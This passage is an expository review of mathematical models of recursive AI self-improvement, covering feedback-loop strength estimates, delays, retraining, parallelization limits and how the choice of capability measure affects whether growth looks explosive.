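Here c measures how strongly intelligence affects the growth of compute. Growth is exponential if c is 1 and explosive if c is above 1, whatever the value of α. This result depends on the exponents in the first equation adding up to 1. If they were 0.5 and 0.4 instead, growth would be explosive only if c were above 1.25, so a slight diminishing return that the modeller left out for simplicity would raise the threshold by a quarter.

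The strength of the loop also depends on whether we count the output of one company or of the whole economy. A single AI company can already buy more chips as its revenue grows, without much effect on chip prices. The loop looks much weaker for the whole economy. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives in which nine in ten said AI had not affected their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years.

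### An estimate for today's AI

Cunningham and colleagues tried to estimate whether the total is already above 1. They left out the economic loops, partly for simplicity and partly because they expect those loops to be slower. They measured capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines scores from many benchmarks into one number. The strength of the research loop is the product of three quantities: the return to research, the gain in research effort per index point, and the number of index points that better algorithms bring.

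The return to research is the ratio r from the previous section, where threefold yearly growth in both efficiency and research input gave a value of 1. Cunningham and colleagues calculate the growth of research input by averaging the growth in staff, experimental compute and the compute that runs AI for research, weighted by what companies spend on each. The weights assume that a company that keeps its costs down will spend more on the inputs that contribute more. If companies misjudge how much each input contributes, the weights will reflect their mistakes.

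For the third quantity, they compared the index scores of many models with the compute used to train them. The slope is about 6.5, so doubling training compute adds about 4.5 points. They assume that doubling algorithmic efficiency has the same effect.

With a return of 1, research effort has to double to produce another doubling of efficiency. One doubling of efficiency adds 4.5 index points, so the threshold is reached when those 4.5 points double research effort. To do that, research effort must grow by about 15 per cent per point, compounded continuously. Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point higher than its predecessor, Opus 4.7, so Anthropic would reach the threshold if switching to the newer model made its research 15 per cent more productive.

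The estimate of the actual gain starts with Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which Anthropic released in February 2025 together with its coding tool, Claude Code. Studies at the time did not clearly show that AI made engineers more productive, and one found that it slowed them down. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points higher. In an Anthropic survey published in April 2026, the company's engineers reported that Claude made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is 9 per cent per point, compounded. This puts the strength of the loop at about 0.56, a little over half of what self-sustaining acceleration requires.

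Every part of this estimate is uncertain. The table shows how the result changes if we alter one assumption at a time.

| Assumption | Gain per point | Threshold | Loop strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 9% | 15% | 0.56 |
| AI only doubled engineers' productivity | 4% | 15% | 0.28 |
| Labour is a third of research effort | 3% | 15% | 0.19 |
| The whole gain came in the last 8 points | 17% | 15% | 1.13 |
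| Efficiency grows 2.5-fold a year | 9% | 18% | 0.47 |
| Efficiency grows tenfold a year | 9% | 7% | 1.18 |

The engineers' figure is probably too high, as Cunningham and colleagues point out. A METR survey of technical workers found self-reported gains of 1.4 to 2 times. The engineers were also describing only their own work, and research depends on experiments too. A 2024 estimate puts salaries at around a third of the cost of training a model. If labour accounts for the same share of research effort, a fourfold gain in labour raises total effort by only about 60 per cent. The engineers' survey also appeared in the documentation for a different model, Claude Mythos Preview, so the 16-point distance used in the calculation may be wrong.

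The strongest reason to think the estimate is too low is that it averages over more than a year of progress, and later improvements have probably helped more than earlier ones. When Anthropic compared Claude with human researchers on decisions about what to do next in AI research, its 2025 models did better half the time and Mythos Preview did better 64 per cent of the time. The whole fourfold gain probably did not come in the last eight points, but the gain from the newest models could be well above 9 per cent even if the average is right.

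OpenAI's hundredfold increase in the share of research compute that runs AI for coding is harder to interpret. It suggests that AI has become much more useful in research, but as the previous section explained, it may also mean a lower return to research. Comparing this year's inputs with this year's progress could also be misleading. If inputs suddenly grow twice as fast, efficiency takes time to respond, so the measured return at first falls by half even though nothing about research has changed. Because the method relies on steady growth, it will be least reliable if growth starts to accelerate.

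The calculation also holds compute fixed, and even a modest economic loop could bring the total to 1. With a research loop of 0.56, the other loops would need to add 0.44. If capability responds to training compute with the same slope of 6.5, each index point would have to raise an AI company's budget by about 7 per cent, or threefold over the 16 points between Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Opus 4.8. AI companies' revenue has been growing about threefold a year, and those 16 points took more than a year. But higher capability didn't cause all of that growth, and most of the companies' money comes from investors. They also can't all buy more chips at once unless chipmakers build more factories. So this doesn't show that the total is above 1, but an estimate of 0.56 for algorithms alone is only weak evidence that it is below 1.

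METR's *Economics of recursive self improvement* (2026), a short note by two of the paper's authors, calls the calibration "very loose" and a first draft. They consider the effect of capability on the speed of algorithmic progress the most uncertain relationship in the model, and they cannot rule out a long and rapid acceleration.

### What the companies have not published

Cunningham and colleagues also suggest a way to estimate the gain per point without relying on engineers' own estimates of their productivity. A more capable AI researcher is worth a larger number of weaker ones. Older data on the trade-off between training a model for longer and running it for longer suggest that a gain of one index point is equivalent to running 15 to 30 per cent more copies of the AI. Multiplying this percentage by the share of research spending that goes on running AI gives the effect on total research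 effort.

At 30 per cent, a company would have to spend about half its research budget on running AI to reach the threshold, and at 15 per cent it would have to spend all of it. The companies have not published the share of their research budgets that they spend on running AI. OpenAI's hundredfold figure gives the growth but not the starting point, so the share could have risen from 0.01 to 1 per cent or from 0.5 to 50 per cent.

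The paper lists other information that AI companies could release.

| Quantity | What outsiders know | What companies could publish |
|---|---|---|
| Growth in algorithmic efficiency | Estimates from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year | Training compute for models since 2024 |
| Research staff | Total employees at some companies | Numbers of researchers and engineers, by seniority |
| Experimental compute | Its share of research compute at a few developers | Spending by research area, over time |
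| Compute for running AI in research | No spending figures | Spending by research area, over time |
| Total research spending | Some compute spending, from public filings | Yearly totals and an index of input prices |
| Effect of better models on research | Surveys, benchmarks and counts of code | Randomised trials that compare models |

The last row would help most, since it concerns the link that METR's note calls the most uncertain. Existing studies mostly compare working with AI and working without it, but the calibration requires knowing how much more a team achieves with a model that scores a point or two higher. A company could measure this by giving randomly chosen teams access to its new model a few weeks early. Counting lines of code is a poor substitute for such a trial. Anthropic reported an eightfold rise in the lines of code its engineers merged per day between 2024 and the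 second quarter of 2026. Even if eight times the code meant eight times the research, spreading that gain over 16 points would give 13 per cent per point, still slightly below the threshold.

### Laboratories that learn from one another

A company's improvements also help its competitors, through published papers, shared software and researchers who change jobs. In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) asks whether this can push a group of laboratories over the threshold when none of them would cross it alone.

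His capability variable measures how much more cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks at a given quality. For a single laboratory, he divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which further progress gets harder, and calls the result a reproduction number. It is much like the multiplication factor in Fermi's reactor. If it is above 1, a small improvement leads to larger ones over successive development cycles, and if it is below 1, the effects die away. In the simple labour model, this number equals r.

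Burtsev also accounts for lost improvements, such as a good idea from AI that nobody tests or that never makes it into the next model. If the potential feedback is 0.8 and progress gets harder at a rate of 0.5, the reproduction number is 1.6, but it falls to 0.8 if only half of the potential gain survives. A laboratory could therefore cross the threshold by getting better at checking and using AI's work, without a more capable model.

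More money or staff speeds up research in his model but leaves the reproduction number unchanged, so fast progress is not evidence that a laboratory has crossed the threshold. This result assumes that spending doesn't depend on capability. If better AI attracts more money, spending becomes part of the feedback, as in the economic loops above.

For several laboratories, Burtsev uses a matrix with each laboratory's reproduction number on the diagonal and the transfers between laboratories in the other cells. The largest eigenvalue again determines whether the system is above the threshold. Suppose three laboratories each have a reproduction number of 0.7, and each also gains 0.2 from an improvement at either of the others. An equal improvement at all three returns as 0.7 + 0.2 + 0.2, or 1.1 times its original size, so together they are above the threshold.

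None of the three laboratories would easily notice this. If one laboratory makes an improvement worth 1 unit, its own share of the later gains is 0.70, 0.57, 0.53 and 0.53 over the next four rounds, while the total for all three is 1.10, 1.21, 1.33 and 1.46. That laboratory would see its share shrink for three rounds and then rise very slowly.

Burtsev compares three hypothetical networks. He sets a ceiling on capability and places artificial general intelligence (AGI) halfway to it and artificial superintelligence (ASI) at 80 per cent. Without any feedback, AGI would take 24 years and ASI would take 96 years. He chose the 24-year figure to match a survey of experts.

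| Network | Research effort | Feedback delay | Years to AGI | Years to ASI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Closed laboratories that share little | 1.0 | 0.3 years | 10.4 | 16.5 |
| Open network that shares a lot | 0.8 | 0.5 years | 9.8 | 12.6 |
| Competing blocs that share unevenly | 1.2 | 1 year | 9.0 | 13.4 |

The open network reaches ASI first, even though it puts in the least effort and every laboratory in it is below the threshold on its own. The competing blocs reach AGI sooner because they work harder, but take longer to go from AGI to ASI. Burtsev chose all the feedback strengths for illustration, so the dates are not forecasts. The scenarios also differ in several ways at once. The comparison shows that sharing can matter more than effort, but not that it does in the real AI industry.

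This makes the estimate of 0.56 harder to interpret. The gain per index point comes from one company's engineers, while the figure for algorithmic progress reflects work across the field, including ideas that laboratories took from one another. The estimate therefore already includes some of the transfers that Burtsev describes, so adding them would count them twice. To separate them, researchers would need to know how much of each laboratory's progress began elsewhere, which Burtsev lists among the quantities that still need measuring.

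## When each improvement arrives

In an equation such as dA/dt = A^2, the growth rate depends on the current value of A, so each gain starts producing further gains immediately. Real self-modifications take longer, because somebody has to find an improvement, test it and often train a new model with it before it can help produce the next one. Below, A can stand for software efficiency, as in the last two sections, or for any other measure of AI capability with no upper limit.

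If A starts at 1, the equation sends it to infinity at time 1. Suppose instead that gains arrive in steps one unit of time apart, and that the AI works at its old level until each step is complete. Each step then adds A^2 to A, so A is 2 at time 1, followed by 6, 42, 1,806 and about 3.3 million at the next four steps. This growth is still super-exponential, but A stays finite after any number of steps because each one adds a finite amount.

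Shorter steps bring the staircase closer to the curve.

| Step length | A at time 1 | Time at which A passes 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 4 |
| 0.1 | 6.1 | 1.4 |
| 0.01 | 30 | 1.04 |
| Continuous | infinite | 0.99 |

With steps of 0.01, A passes 100 only 5 per cent later than the equation predicts. It still never becomes infinite.

### Ord's theorem

Ord lets the generation time change from one trip round the loop to the next. He proves that A then goes to infinity at a finite time only if the infinite series of generation times has a finite sum and the total of the gains grows without limit.

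Suppose the step lengths add up to four years. Infinitely many steps then finish within four years, and if their gains have no finite total, A passes every level before the four years are up. If the step lengths have no finite total, only finitely many steps finish before any given date, and since each gain is finite, A is still finite on that date. If the gains have a finite total, A can never rise by more than that total, however quickly the steps come.

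However large the gains from each step, there is no singularity if the steps shorten too slowly. In one of Ord's examples, the nth step takes 1/n as long as the first, and each step multiplies A by 2^A. In another, the nth step takes 1/n^1.01 as long as the first and adds only 1/n to A. If A starts at 1 in both, then after four steps, which together take about twice as long as the first step alone, A has 620 digits in the first example and is about 3.1 in the second. But only the second has a singularity, after about 101 times the length of its first step. The theorem is therefore a poor guide to which process is faster over any period we care about. The two are also hard to tell apart by their timing, since even their twelfth steps differ in length by only 2.5 per cent.

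The doubling time can also shrink without leading to a singularity. Suppose a quantity grows through the sequence 1, 2, 6, 42, 1,806, and each step takes one unit of time. The doubling time over successive steps is 1, 0.63, 0.36 and 0.18 units. Someone who plotted these figures might extrapolate to a date for the singularity, but there is no such date, because the steps never get shorter. Doubling time depends on both the length of a step and the size of the gain, whereas a singularity requires the steps themselves to shrink towards zero.

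### A shortest possible step

The steps do get shorter in the simplified version of Solomonoff's model, where computing speed doubles after 2 years, then after another year, then after six months, and so on, becoming infinite after four years. If no step can take less than three months, perhaps because making a new chip always takes at least that long, the steps last 2 years, 1 year, 6 months, 3 months, 3 months and so on. Speed has then risen 16-fold after 3.75 years and 32-fold after four years, and it continues to double every three months.

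The size of the minimum matters a great deal.

| Shortest possible step | Thousandfold gain after | Millionfold gain after |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4.0 years | 4.0 years |
| 1 month | 4.3 years | 5.1 years |
| 3 months | 5.3 years | 7.8 years |
| 1 year | 11 years | 21 years |

Any minimum time for each improvement, however short, removes the singularity, but a minimum of one month hardly changes the date of the thousandfold gain. The minimum has to be closer to a year to slow that gain to a pace people might keep up with.

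Ord thinks it very unlikely that anyone could bring generation times arbitrarily close to zero. He expects an intelligence explosion to begin at the exponential pace of human research and speed up as AI shortens each generation. Once generations can get no shorter, he expects growth to settle into a much faster exponential, then level off as A approaches some ceiling. This sequence requires each generation to multiply A by about the same factor. If each generation added a fixed amount instead, A would eventually grow linearly. If the factor kept growing, as in 1, 2, 6, 42, growth would stay super-exponential even with generations of fixed length.

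Even without a singularity, the faster exponential growth could be rapid enough to cause concern. Ord points out that if AI made research ten times as fast, with no further acceleration, each year would bring a decade of progress.

### Feedback that arrives late

Research doesn't stop while a laboratory waits for its last improvement to take effect. A delay equation can describe this better than a staircase. It makes growth today depend on A as it was some time ago:

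dA/dt at time t = f(A(t − T))

If the delay T is six months, growth over the next six months depends only on values that A has already had. Those values are finite, so A stays finite over that period, and the same reasoning applies to every six months after that. A fixed delay therefore rules out a singularity, just as a fixed step does.

*The Singularity Has a Distribution* (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2026) adds a fixed delay to a model of fully automated AI research and finds that growth can still be fast. In the long run, the number of digits in A is multiplied by r once per delay, where r is the returns to software research. With r at 1.2 and a delay of six months, the number of digits doubles about every 23 months. If A took 23 months to grow from a million to a trillion, it would take only another 23 to grow from a trillion to a trillion trillion.

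Burtsev uses a delay equation to ask how much more research effort can speed up the feedback. His capability variable x is the logarithm of how much more cheaply AI can do a fixed set of tasks. He follows a small extra improvement, ξ, on top of the progress that a laboratory would have made anyway:

dξ/dt = −vσξ(t) + vgξ(t − τ)

Here v is the speed of ordinary progress, which more staff or compute would raise. The first term on the right is the immediate slowdown as each improvement makes the laboratory's next problems harder, at a rate σ. The second term is the help that the improvement gives to later research. This help has strength g and arrives only after the delay τ. The reproduction number R from the previous section is g/σ.

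If ξ grows as e^(λt), substituting this into the equation and dividing by vσ gives

λ/(vσ) + 1 = R e^(−λτ)

As research effort rises, v rises and λ/(vσ) shrinks towards zero. The equation then reduces to e^(λτ) = R, so the growth rate λ approaches ln(R)/τ and can't exceed it. Each trip round the loop multiplies the gain by R. With enough effort, a laboratory exploits each returning gain almost at once and then has to wait for the next one, and adding researchers doesn't shorten that wait.

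If R is 1.5 and τ is half a year, the growth rate can't exceed 0.81 a year, so doubling takes at least about 10 months.

| Research effort (vσ, per year) | Doubling time without delay | Doubling time with a six-month delay |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 17 months | 28 months |
| 10 | 1.7 months | 12 months |
| 100 | 5 days | 10.5 months |
| No limit | 0 | 10.3 months |

A tenfold increase in effort, from 10 to 100, saves less than two months. Halving the delay would halve the lower limit to about five months, while raising R from 1.5 to 2 instead would cut it to six months. The lead from the extra improvement, measured in x, is the quantity that doubles. Since x is a logarithm, a lead that cuts the cost of running AI to a half becomes one that cuts it to a quarter, and then to a sixteenth. The calculation holds only while R and τ stay roughly constant.

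Whatever the delay, the feedback amplifies itself only if R is above 1. But if R is only 1.05, a six-month delay makes the doubling time at least seven years, so a laboratory could cross the threshold and see little change for a long time. Delayed neutrons slowed the chain reaction in Fermi's reactor in a similar way.

Burtsev chose the six-month delay because it seemed plausible, and he used delays of 0.3 to 1 year in his comparison of research networks. With R at 1.5, the shortest possible doubling time ranges from 6 to 21 months across those delays.

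### How long real steps take

Ord gives rough figures for how long different improvements take. An AI agent can redesign its scaffold, the software that manages its prompts and tools, in seconds. Improving pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, takes months. He estimates that designing a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography, the method that prints the finest features on today's chips, would take decades. The slowest of these improvements takes hundreds of millions of times as long as the fastest. Ord meant these figures as illustrations, and nobody has published a systematic set of measurements.

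A slower loop can set the pace even when a faster one is running. Ord expects an agent that keeps rewriting its scaffold to run out of improvements quickly if the model inside stays the same. Suppose that a company trains a new model every six months, each twice as capable as the last, and that a better scaffold adds 50 per cent within a day. The company then has to wait for the next model before capability rises again. If 50 per cent is the most that any scaffold can ever add, capability jumps once and then doubles every six months as before. If each new model makes possible another 50 per cent on top of earlier scaffold gains, capability triples every six months, a doubling time of 3.8 months.

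According to Forethought's *Will the Need to Retrain AI Models from Scratch Block a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a research note by Tom Davidson, training a leading model took about three months in March 2025, but one to two years passed between one frontier model and the next. This generation time was much longer than the training run because a company also has to find improvements worth training into a model. Training runs had been getting longer, but *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) cites a July 2025 forecast by Emberson and Edelman that frontier runs would probably stop getting longer by around 2027.

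It can also be hard to tell when a step has finished. Li and colleagues recount that OpenAI released 722 mathematical manuscripts produced by an internal model on 6 October 2026, then withdrew three of them a day later because of a sign error. A computer can check the proofs in many of the others, but some have only an informal argument that could still be wrong. If results like these were contributions to AI research, it would matter a great deal whether we dated them from when the model produced them, when someone verified them or when they went into a new system. A delay equation uses the last of these dates, which is the hardest to observe from outside.

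Construction is slower still, because data centres need power, cooling and networks as well as chips. In one of Burtsev's cases, superintelligence needs a hundred times as much computing capacity as AGI, and physical capacity grows by 28 per cent a year. Without construction limits, the move from AGI to superintelligence takes 11.8 years. If there is twice as much capacity as AGI needs when the software reaches AGI, capacity later runs short and the move takes about 15.6 years by his figures. If there is eight times as much, construction causes no delay. Slow loops may therefore have no effect for years if people have built enough spare capacity beforehand.

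### Retraining from scratch

Of these delays, people who model software research have studied retraining the most. Davidson estimates that, once AI does all the research, software efficiency would have to double about five times before software progress became twice as fast. This corresponds to a growth exponent of 1.2 in the power-law equation. But to make the whole cycle twice as fast, the company must also train each new model in half the time. Davidson's solution is to use one extra doubling of efficiency to train an equally good model with half the compute, in half the time, instead of training a better one.

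With retraining, efficiency must therefore double six times instead of five to double the pace, and the exponent falls to 1.17. Acceleration continues but takes about 20 per cent longer. The delay is proportionally larger when acceleration would otherwise be very rapid. If one doubling of efficiency would have been enough to double the pace, retraining means two are needed, and the time to the singularity increases by about 70 per cent.

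Davidson also built a simple spreadsheet model, which gave much longer delays. The model starts just after a company has trained an AGI, when algorithms are already improving about ten times as fast as they were in early 2025. In the version with retraining, half of the compute goes to finding better algorithms and half to using those algorithms to train the AI further. The table shows how many months pass before software efficiency becomes infinite.

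| Doublings of efficiency needed to double the pace | No retraining | First training run took 30 days | First training run took 100 days |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4.3 | 8 months | 16 months | 27 months |
| 3 | 5 months | 10 months | 16 months |
| 1.5 | 1.3 months | 3.2 months | 4.6 months |

The two methods disagree because they make different assumptions about what happens before full automation. The 20 per cent figure applies if AI takes over research gradually, so that companies have already shortened their training runs by the time progress becomes very fast. The spreadsheet models a sudden change, after which progress is ten times as fast but the latest model still took 100 days to train. At first, better algorithms can add little to what those 100 days of training achieved. Davidson calls the analysis a rough research note, so "5 months" and "16 months" are not forecasts. Together, the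 two methods suggest that retraining could make the acceleration take between about 20 per cent longer and about three times as long, depending on how abruptly automation arrives.

Both methods still end in a singularity, since they allow training times to shrink without limit. By Ord's theorem, a singularity could not happen if even the shortest useful training run took a week. Davidson says that AI capabilities would reach some other limit first. He also notes that some improvements, such as better prompts, better tool use and more efficient ways to run a model, don't require retraining. His model leaves these out, and they could make a takeoff faster if they were large.

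Halving the compute a training run needs halves its duration only if the company can still spread the work over as many chips as before. Davidson warns that retraining could slow an intelligence explosion much more if the company can't do this.

### Too many researchers at once

Research in general is hard to divide among many people. In Jones's equation, each extra researcher adds less than the one before, but always adds something. With λ at 0.6, a hundred thousand times as many researchers make progress a thousand times as fast, and a large enough number could make any amount of progress in an afternoon. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, thinks this is implausible. No number of engineers with today's tools could double the productivity of a robot factory in ten minutes, because they would have to find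 changes, make them and test them, probably several times over.

Trammell therefore puts a ceiling on how much research effort a field can use at any one time. The ceiling depends on what he calls parallelization technology, meaning the tools and methods for dividing work, running the parts simultaneously and combining the results. A system for coordinating a team of AI agents is one example. Unlike the compute bottleneck discussed earlier, which came from having too few chips for the available researchers, this ceiling applies even to a laboratory with plenty of both.

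One reason for the ceiling is that some computations have to wait for the results of others. A company also can't try every possible model at once, because even if each of a model's ten trillion parameters could only be 0 or 1, there would be 2^(10 trillion) versions to test. *The Serial Scaling Hypothesis* (Liu, Preechakul et al., 2026) argues that some problems, including physical simulations and sequences of decisions, are inherently serial, so processors working in parallel can't solve them efficiently. Serial work is one way a minimum generation time can arise. If ten days of a hundred-day experiment are serial, adding more chips can't shorten it to less than ten days, although faster chips or a different method might.

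The other reason is that researchers have to avoid duplicating each other's work and learn from each other's results. Some early evidence suggests that AI agents find this difficult. *Does AI speed up research?* reports that, as of March 2026, agents could find improvements to leading algorithms worth about a week of professional human work, but that running an agent twice did not produce two weeks' worth. The agents were finding the easiest improvements, so the second agent found mostly the same ones as the first.

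Trammell expects AI researchers to be easier to coordinate than people in some ways. New copies can start with everything the others know, and they can share code and experiment logs without years of training. He thinks this could raise the ceiling a great deal in one jump. But copies of the same model tend to have the same biases. He suggests that a hundred Einsteins might have taken longer to advance quantum mechanics than one Einstein and one Bohr. He expects that developers could eventually make AI researchers more varied than human ones.

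After that jump, growth depends on how quickly the ceiling keeps rising. In the earlier example with λ = 0.6 and β = 0.5, the growth exponent p was 1.1. Suppose the number of researchers a laboratory can use rises as A^m. If m is 1 or more, the ceiling rises at least as fast as the AI workforce, and p stays at 1.1. If m is 0.9, p falls to 1.04, so growth still accelerates but more slowly. If m is 0.8, p is 0.98 and there is no explosion. Trammell reaches the same general conclusion with his own model, in which an explosion may go ahead as usual, happen more slowly or not happen at all, depending on how fast parallelization technology improves.

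This weakens the case for an explosion based on estimates of r. Trammell thinks past research fields were usually short of researchers and equipment, rather than ways to use them together. If so, we can learn little from historical data about a ceiling that those fields rarely reached. An r below 1 is still evidence against an explosion, but an r above 1 is no longer enough to establish one, even if AI can do all the research.

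Trammell doesn't establish that the ceiling is low. He says how fast it rises is an empirical question that researchers have barely studied. To study it, he proposes giving larger and larger groups of AI agents the same problem, such as speeding up NanoGPT training, for a fixed period. The results would show the group size at which additional agents stop helping, and whether better coordination tools change it. The ceiling limits only the gains from adding researchers, so progress could still speed up if each AI researcher became more intelligent.

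### When a smooth curve is good enough

Sometimes the steps are too short to matter. Ord's example is the howl from a microphone placed too close to its loudspeaker. At a distance of 30 metres, the volume rises in steps about a tenth of a second apart, because the sound takes that long to travel from the loudspeaker to the microphone. People often don't notice the steps, and a continuous equation describes the howl well enough for most purposes.

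For AI, the generation time can be compared with the doubling time that the equation predicts. Suppose efficiency doubles in a year at first, p is 1.1 and gains feed back every three months. These three-month steps lengthen the first doubling from 12 months to about 13. After a thousandfold gain, the equation predicts a doubling time of 6 months, and the steps make it about 7. The equation's growth is slightly too fast, but this error is small next to our uncertainty about p. But if p is 2, the predicted doubling times are a year, six months, three months and so on. The third doubling fits within a single three-month step, and from then on the equation includes feedback that the laboratory has not yet received.

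The equation is thus least reliable just before its singularity, where it predicts the fastest growth. A three-month delay may have little effect on an estimate of when AI research will be twice as fast, but it would probably make an estimate of when research will be a thousand times as fast unreliable.

Random timing matters less if improvements are small and frequent. In the model of Li and colleagues, each improvement multiplies A by a fixed factor after a random wait, and the average wait gets shorter as A rises. They prove that this process approaches the continuous equation as the improvements get smaller and more frequent. With an initial doubling time of about 4.5 months and p at 1.39, A reaches infinity after 16.7 months in the continuous equation. The average time in the random model is almost the same if each improvement adds 1 per cent to A, 19 months if each one doubles A, and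 about 25 months if each one multiplies A by ten. The random model still has a singularity because nothing stops the waits from shrinking towards zero, which Ord's theorem requires for a singularity.

But frequent improvements don't guarantee quick feedback. A company might add a small improvement to its software every day, so that a graph of efficiency looks smooth, even though each improvement takes six months to help produce another. The continuous equation would then be wrong despite fitting the graph, and Burtsev's delay equation would be more accurate. Researchers would have to follow individual improvements from their discovery to their use in later research to tell which equation applies. Ord suggests requiring leading AI companies to report their generation times, especially for pretraining and for the reinforcement learning that follows it.

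## What the capability variable measures

A laboratory can report its generation time in months, but it has no comparable unit for the capability it gains in that time. Researchers don't agree on what intelligence is. The computer scientist François Chollet, for example, defines it as how efficiently a system learns new abilities, so a system with many abilities could still score badly. Ord raises the less discussed problem that even if everyone agreed on how to rank AI systems from least to most intelligent, they would still have to assign numbers to them, and whether AI is accelerating can depend on which numbers they choose.

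### Chess ratings

Chess players have Elo ratings, calculated from the results of their games. As Ord explains, a rating is the logarithm of a more basic measure of strength, on which a player twice as strong as an opponent has two-to-one odds of winning. A lead of 400 points means odds of ten to one. Suppose a chess program starts level with an opponent who never improves, then gains 100 points a year. If we ignore draws, its progress looks like this:

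| Year | Rating lead | Odds of winning | Games won |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 4 | 400 | 10 to 1 | 90.9% |
| 8 | 800 | 100 to 1 | 99.0% |
| 12 | 1,200 | 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

The rating lead rises in a straight line, the odds grow exponentially, and the share of games won rises more and more slowly. Ord notes that some papers describe progress in chess as merely linear, in contrast to other fields, when they could equally call it exponential.

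The rate equation for the same program also depends on how capability is measured. If A is the odds, dA/dt = 0.58A and the growth exponent p is 1. If A is the rating lead, dA/dt = 100 and p is 0.

Milder changes of scale also alter the exponent. If A follows the power law with exponent p, then A^m follows one with exponent 1 + (p − 1)/m. An exponent of 1.1 becomes 1.2 if we record the square root of A, and 1.05 if we record its square. All three exponents exceed 1, so the growth is super-exponential on each scale, but an estimate of p means little unless we know which scale was used.

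### What survives a change of scale

Taking a logarithm can remove super-exponential growth. In Ord's earlier example, a measure grows by 10, 20, 30 and then 40 per cent in successive months. Its logarithm, starting from zero, rises to 0.10, 0.28, 0.54 and 0.88. From the second month, the logarithm grows by 191, 95 and then 62 per cent.

Whether a singularity occurs depends less on the choice of measure. In the earlier model of learning, either knowledge and intelligence both went to infinity or neither did. Ord generalises this by calling two measures similar if, whenever either grows without limit, the other does too. A quantity and its logarithm are similar, so a modeller who only wants to know whether the equation has a singularity doesn't need to choose between them.

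When playing strength goes to infinity in a finite time, so does the Elo rating, but almost all of the rating's rise happens too late for anyone to use it as a warning. Suppose strength follows dA/dt = A^2 from a starting value of 1, and goes to infinity after a year. With 1 per cent of the year left, strength has grown a hundredfold, but the rating has risen by only 800 points. With about half a minute left, strength has grown a millionfold and the rating has risen by 2,400 points.

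### When infinity means 100 per cent

The result fails if one measure has a ceiling and the other does not. Ord's counterexample is the mean time between failures, which engineers use to measure reliability. Suppose an AI does one-hour tasks and gets 90 per cent of them right, so it averages ten hours between failures. If its accuracy then rises by one percentage point a year, it fails once every 20 hours after five years and once every 100 hours after nine. After ten years its accuracy is 100 per cent and the mean time between failures is infinite.

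If A is the mean time between failures in hours, it follows

dA/dt = 0.01A^2

which is hyperbolic growth with an exponent of 2. An observer could fit this equation, predict a singularity in year ten and be exactly right, but all that happens in year ten is that the AI stops making mistakes on one-hour tasks. Ord compares this to the coordinate singularities of physics. The first mathematical description of a black hole, from 1916, had an infinity at the event horizon, and physicists took decades to establish that it came from their choice of coordinates.

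The 50 per cent time horizon, a widely used measure of AI progress, has a similar property. It is the length of task, measured by how long a human expert takes, that an AI completes half the time. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. If an AI fails at a constant rate per hour of human work, its horizon is 69 per cent of its mean time between failures, so the horizon goes to infinity as the failure rate falls to zero.

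Ord argues that an AI with an infinite horizon might still learn slowly from new examples or lack creativity, because the tasks don't test for these, and that another system might solve much harder problems with far less compute. He also doubts that a rising horizon would by itself shorten generation times, since the horizon measures the length of the tasks an AI can do, not how fast the AI does them.

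One of the measure's main creators, in a note on its limits, acknowledges a good argument that artificial general intelligence would have an infinite horizon (METR, 2026). If so, the horizon must eventually grow super-exponentially as AI approaches that level, even if people do all the research. Super-exponential growth in the horizon would therefore be poor evidence of recursive self-improvement.

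### Candidates for A

Models of self-improvement need a measure of capability that researchers can estimate and that has some bearing on AI research. The three main candidates differ in what they leave out.

| Measure | What it captures | What it misses | What infinity would mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Computational efficiency | Compute saved in reaching a fixed level of capability | Abilities beyond that level | The same capability for no compute |
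| Epoch Capabilities Index | Performance across many benchmarks | Abilities that no benchmark tests | Perfect scores on every benchmark |
| METR time horizon | Length of software tasks an AI can do | Most other work, and very long tasks | Tasks of any length |

Efficiency has the clearest unit, since people can count compute without agreeing on what intelligence is. But efficiency is defined at a fixed level of capability, which has to mean a fixed score on something, so it depends on another measure of capability. Cunningham and colleagues explain that researchers usually can't observe algorithmic progress directly, so they estimate it as the capability growth that extra training compute doesn't explain. Any error in the capability measure therefore becomes an error in efficiency.

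Efficiency is also a poor measure of abilities that more compute can't produce. Much recent progress has come from training AI on tasks whose answers a computer can check. Ord points out that even unlimited compute might not make today's kind of system good at tasks where nobody can write such a check. Efficiency could then go to infinity while people remained better than AI at some kinds of work.

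Burtsev's measure has a similar limit. It is the logarithm of the factor by which the cost of using AI to do a fixed set of tasks has fallen. A task that no AI could do at any price at the start has no starting cost to compare with, so the measure must leave out new abilities. Burtsev calls it a local coordinate for research capability and does not claim that it measures intelligence in general.

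The Epoch Capabilities Index is broader. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) describes its method, which estimates each benchmark's difficulty and each model's ability together. The method can place two models on the same scale even if they were never tested on the same benchmark, provided that other models' results link the benchmarks. This produces a much longer record than any one benchmark could, because models soon get nearly everything right on a given benchmark.

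But the zero point of the index is arbitrary. According to *Frontier Lag* (2026), an audit of how academic papers evaluate AI, Epoch fixes the scale by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150, so the step between them looks like a 15 per cent gain. If Epoch had chosen 30 and 50, the same step would look like 67 per cent. Using the index directly as A in dA/dt = kA^p would therefore make the exponent p depend on where Epoch put the zero.

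Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by defining capability as the exponential of the index, so each point multiplies capability by 2.7. Their estimate of the strength of the research loop doesn't depend on this choice. If a point multiplied capability by less, capability would respond less to efficiency, but research would respond more to each 1 per cent of capability, and the two changes would cancel out. The choice does affect claims about whether capability is accelerating. A steady gain of ten points a year is exponential growth on their scale, but on the index itself the percentage growth rate falls.

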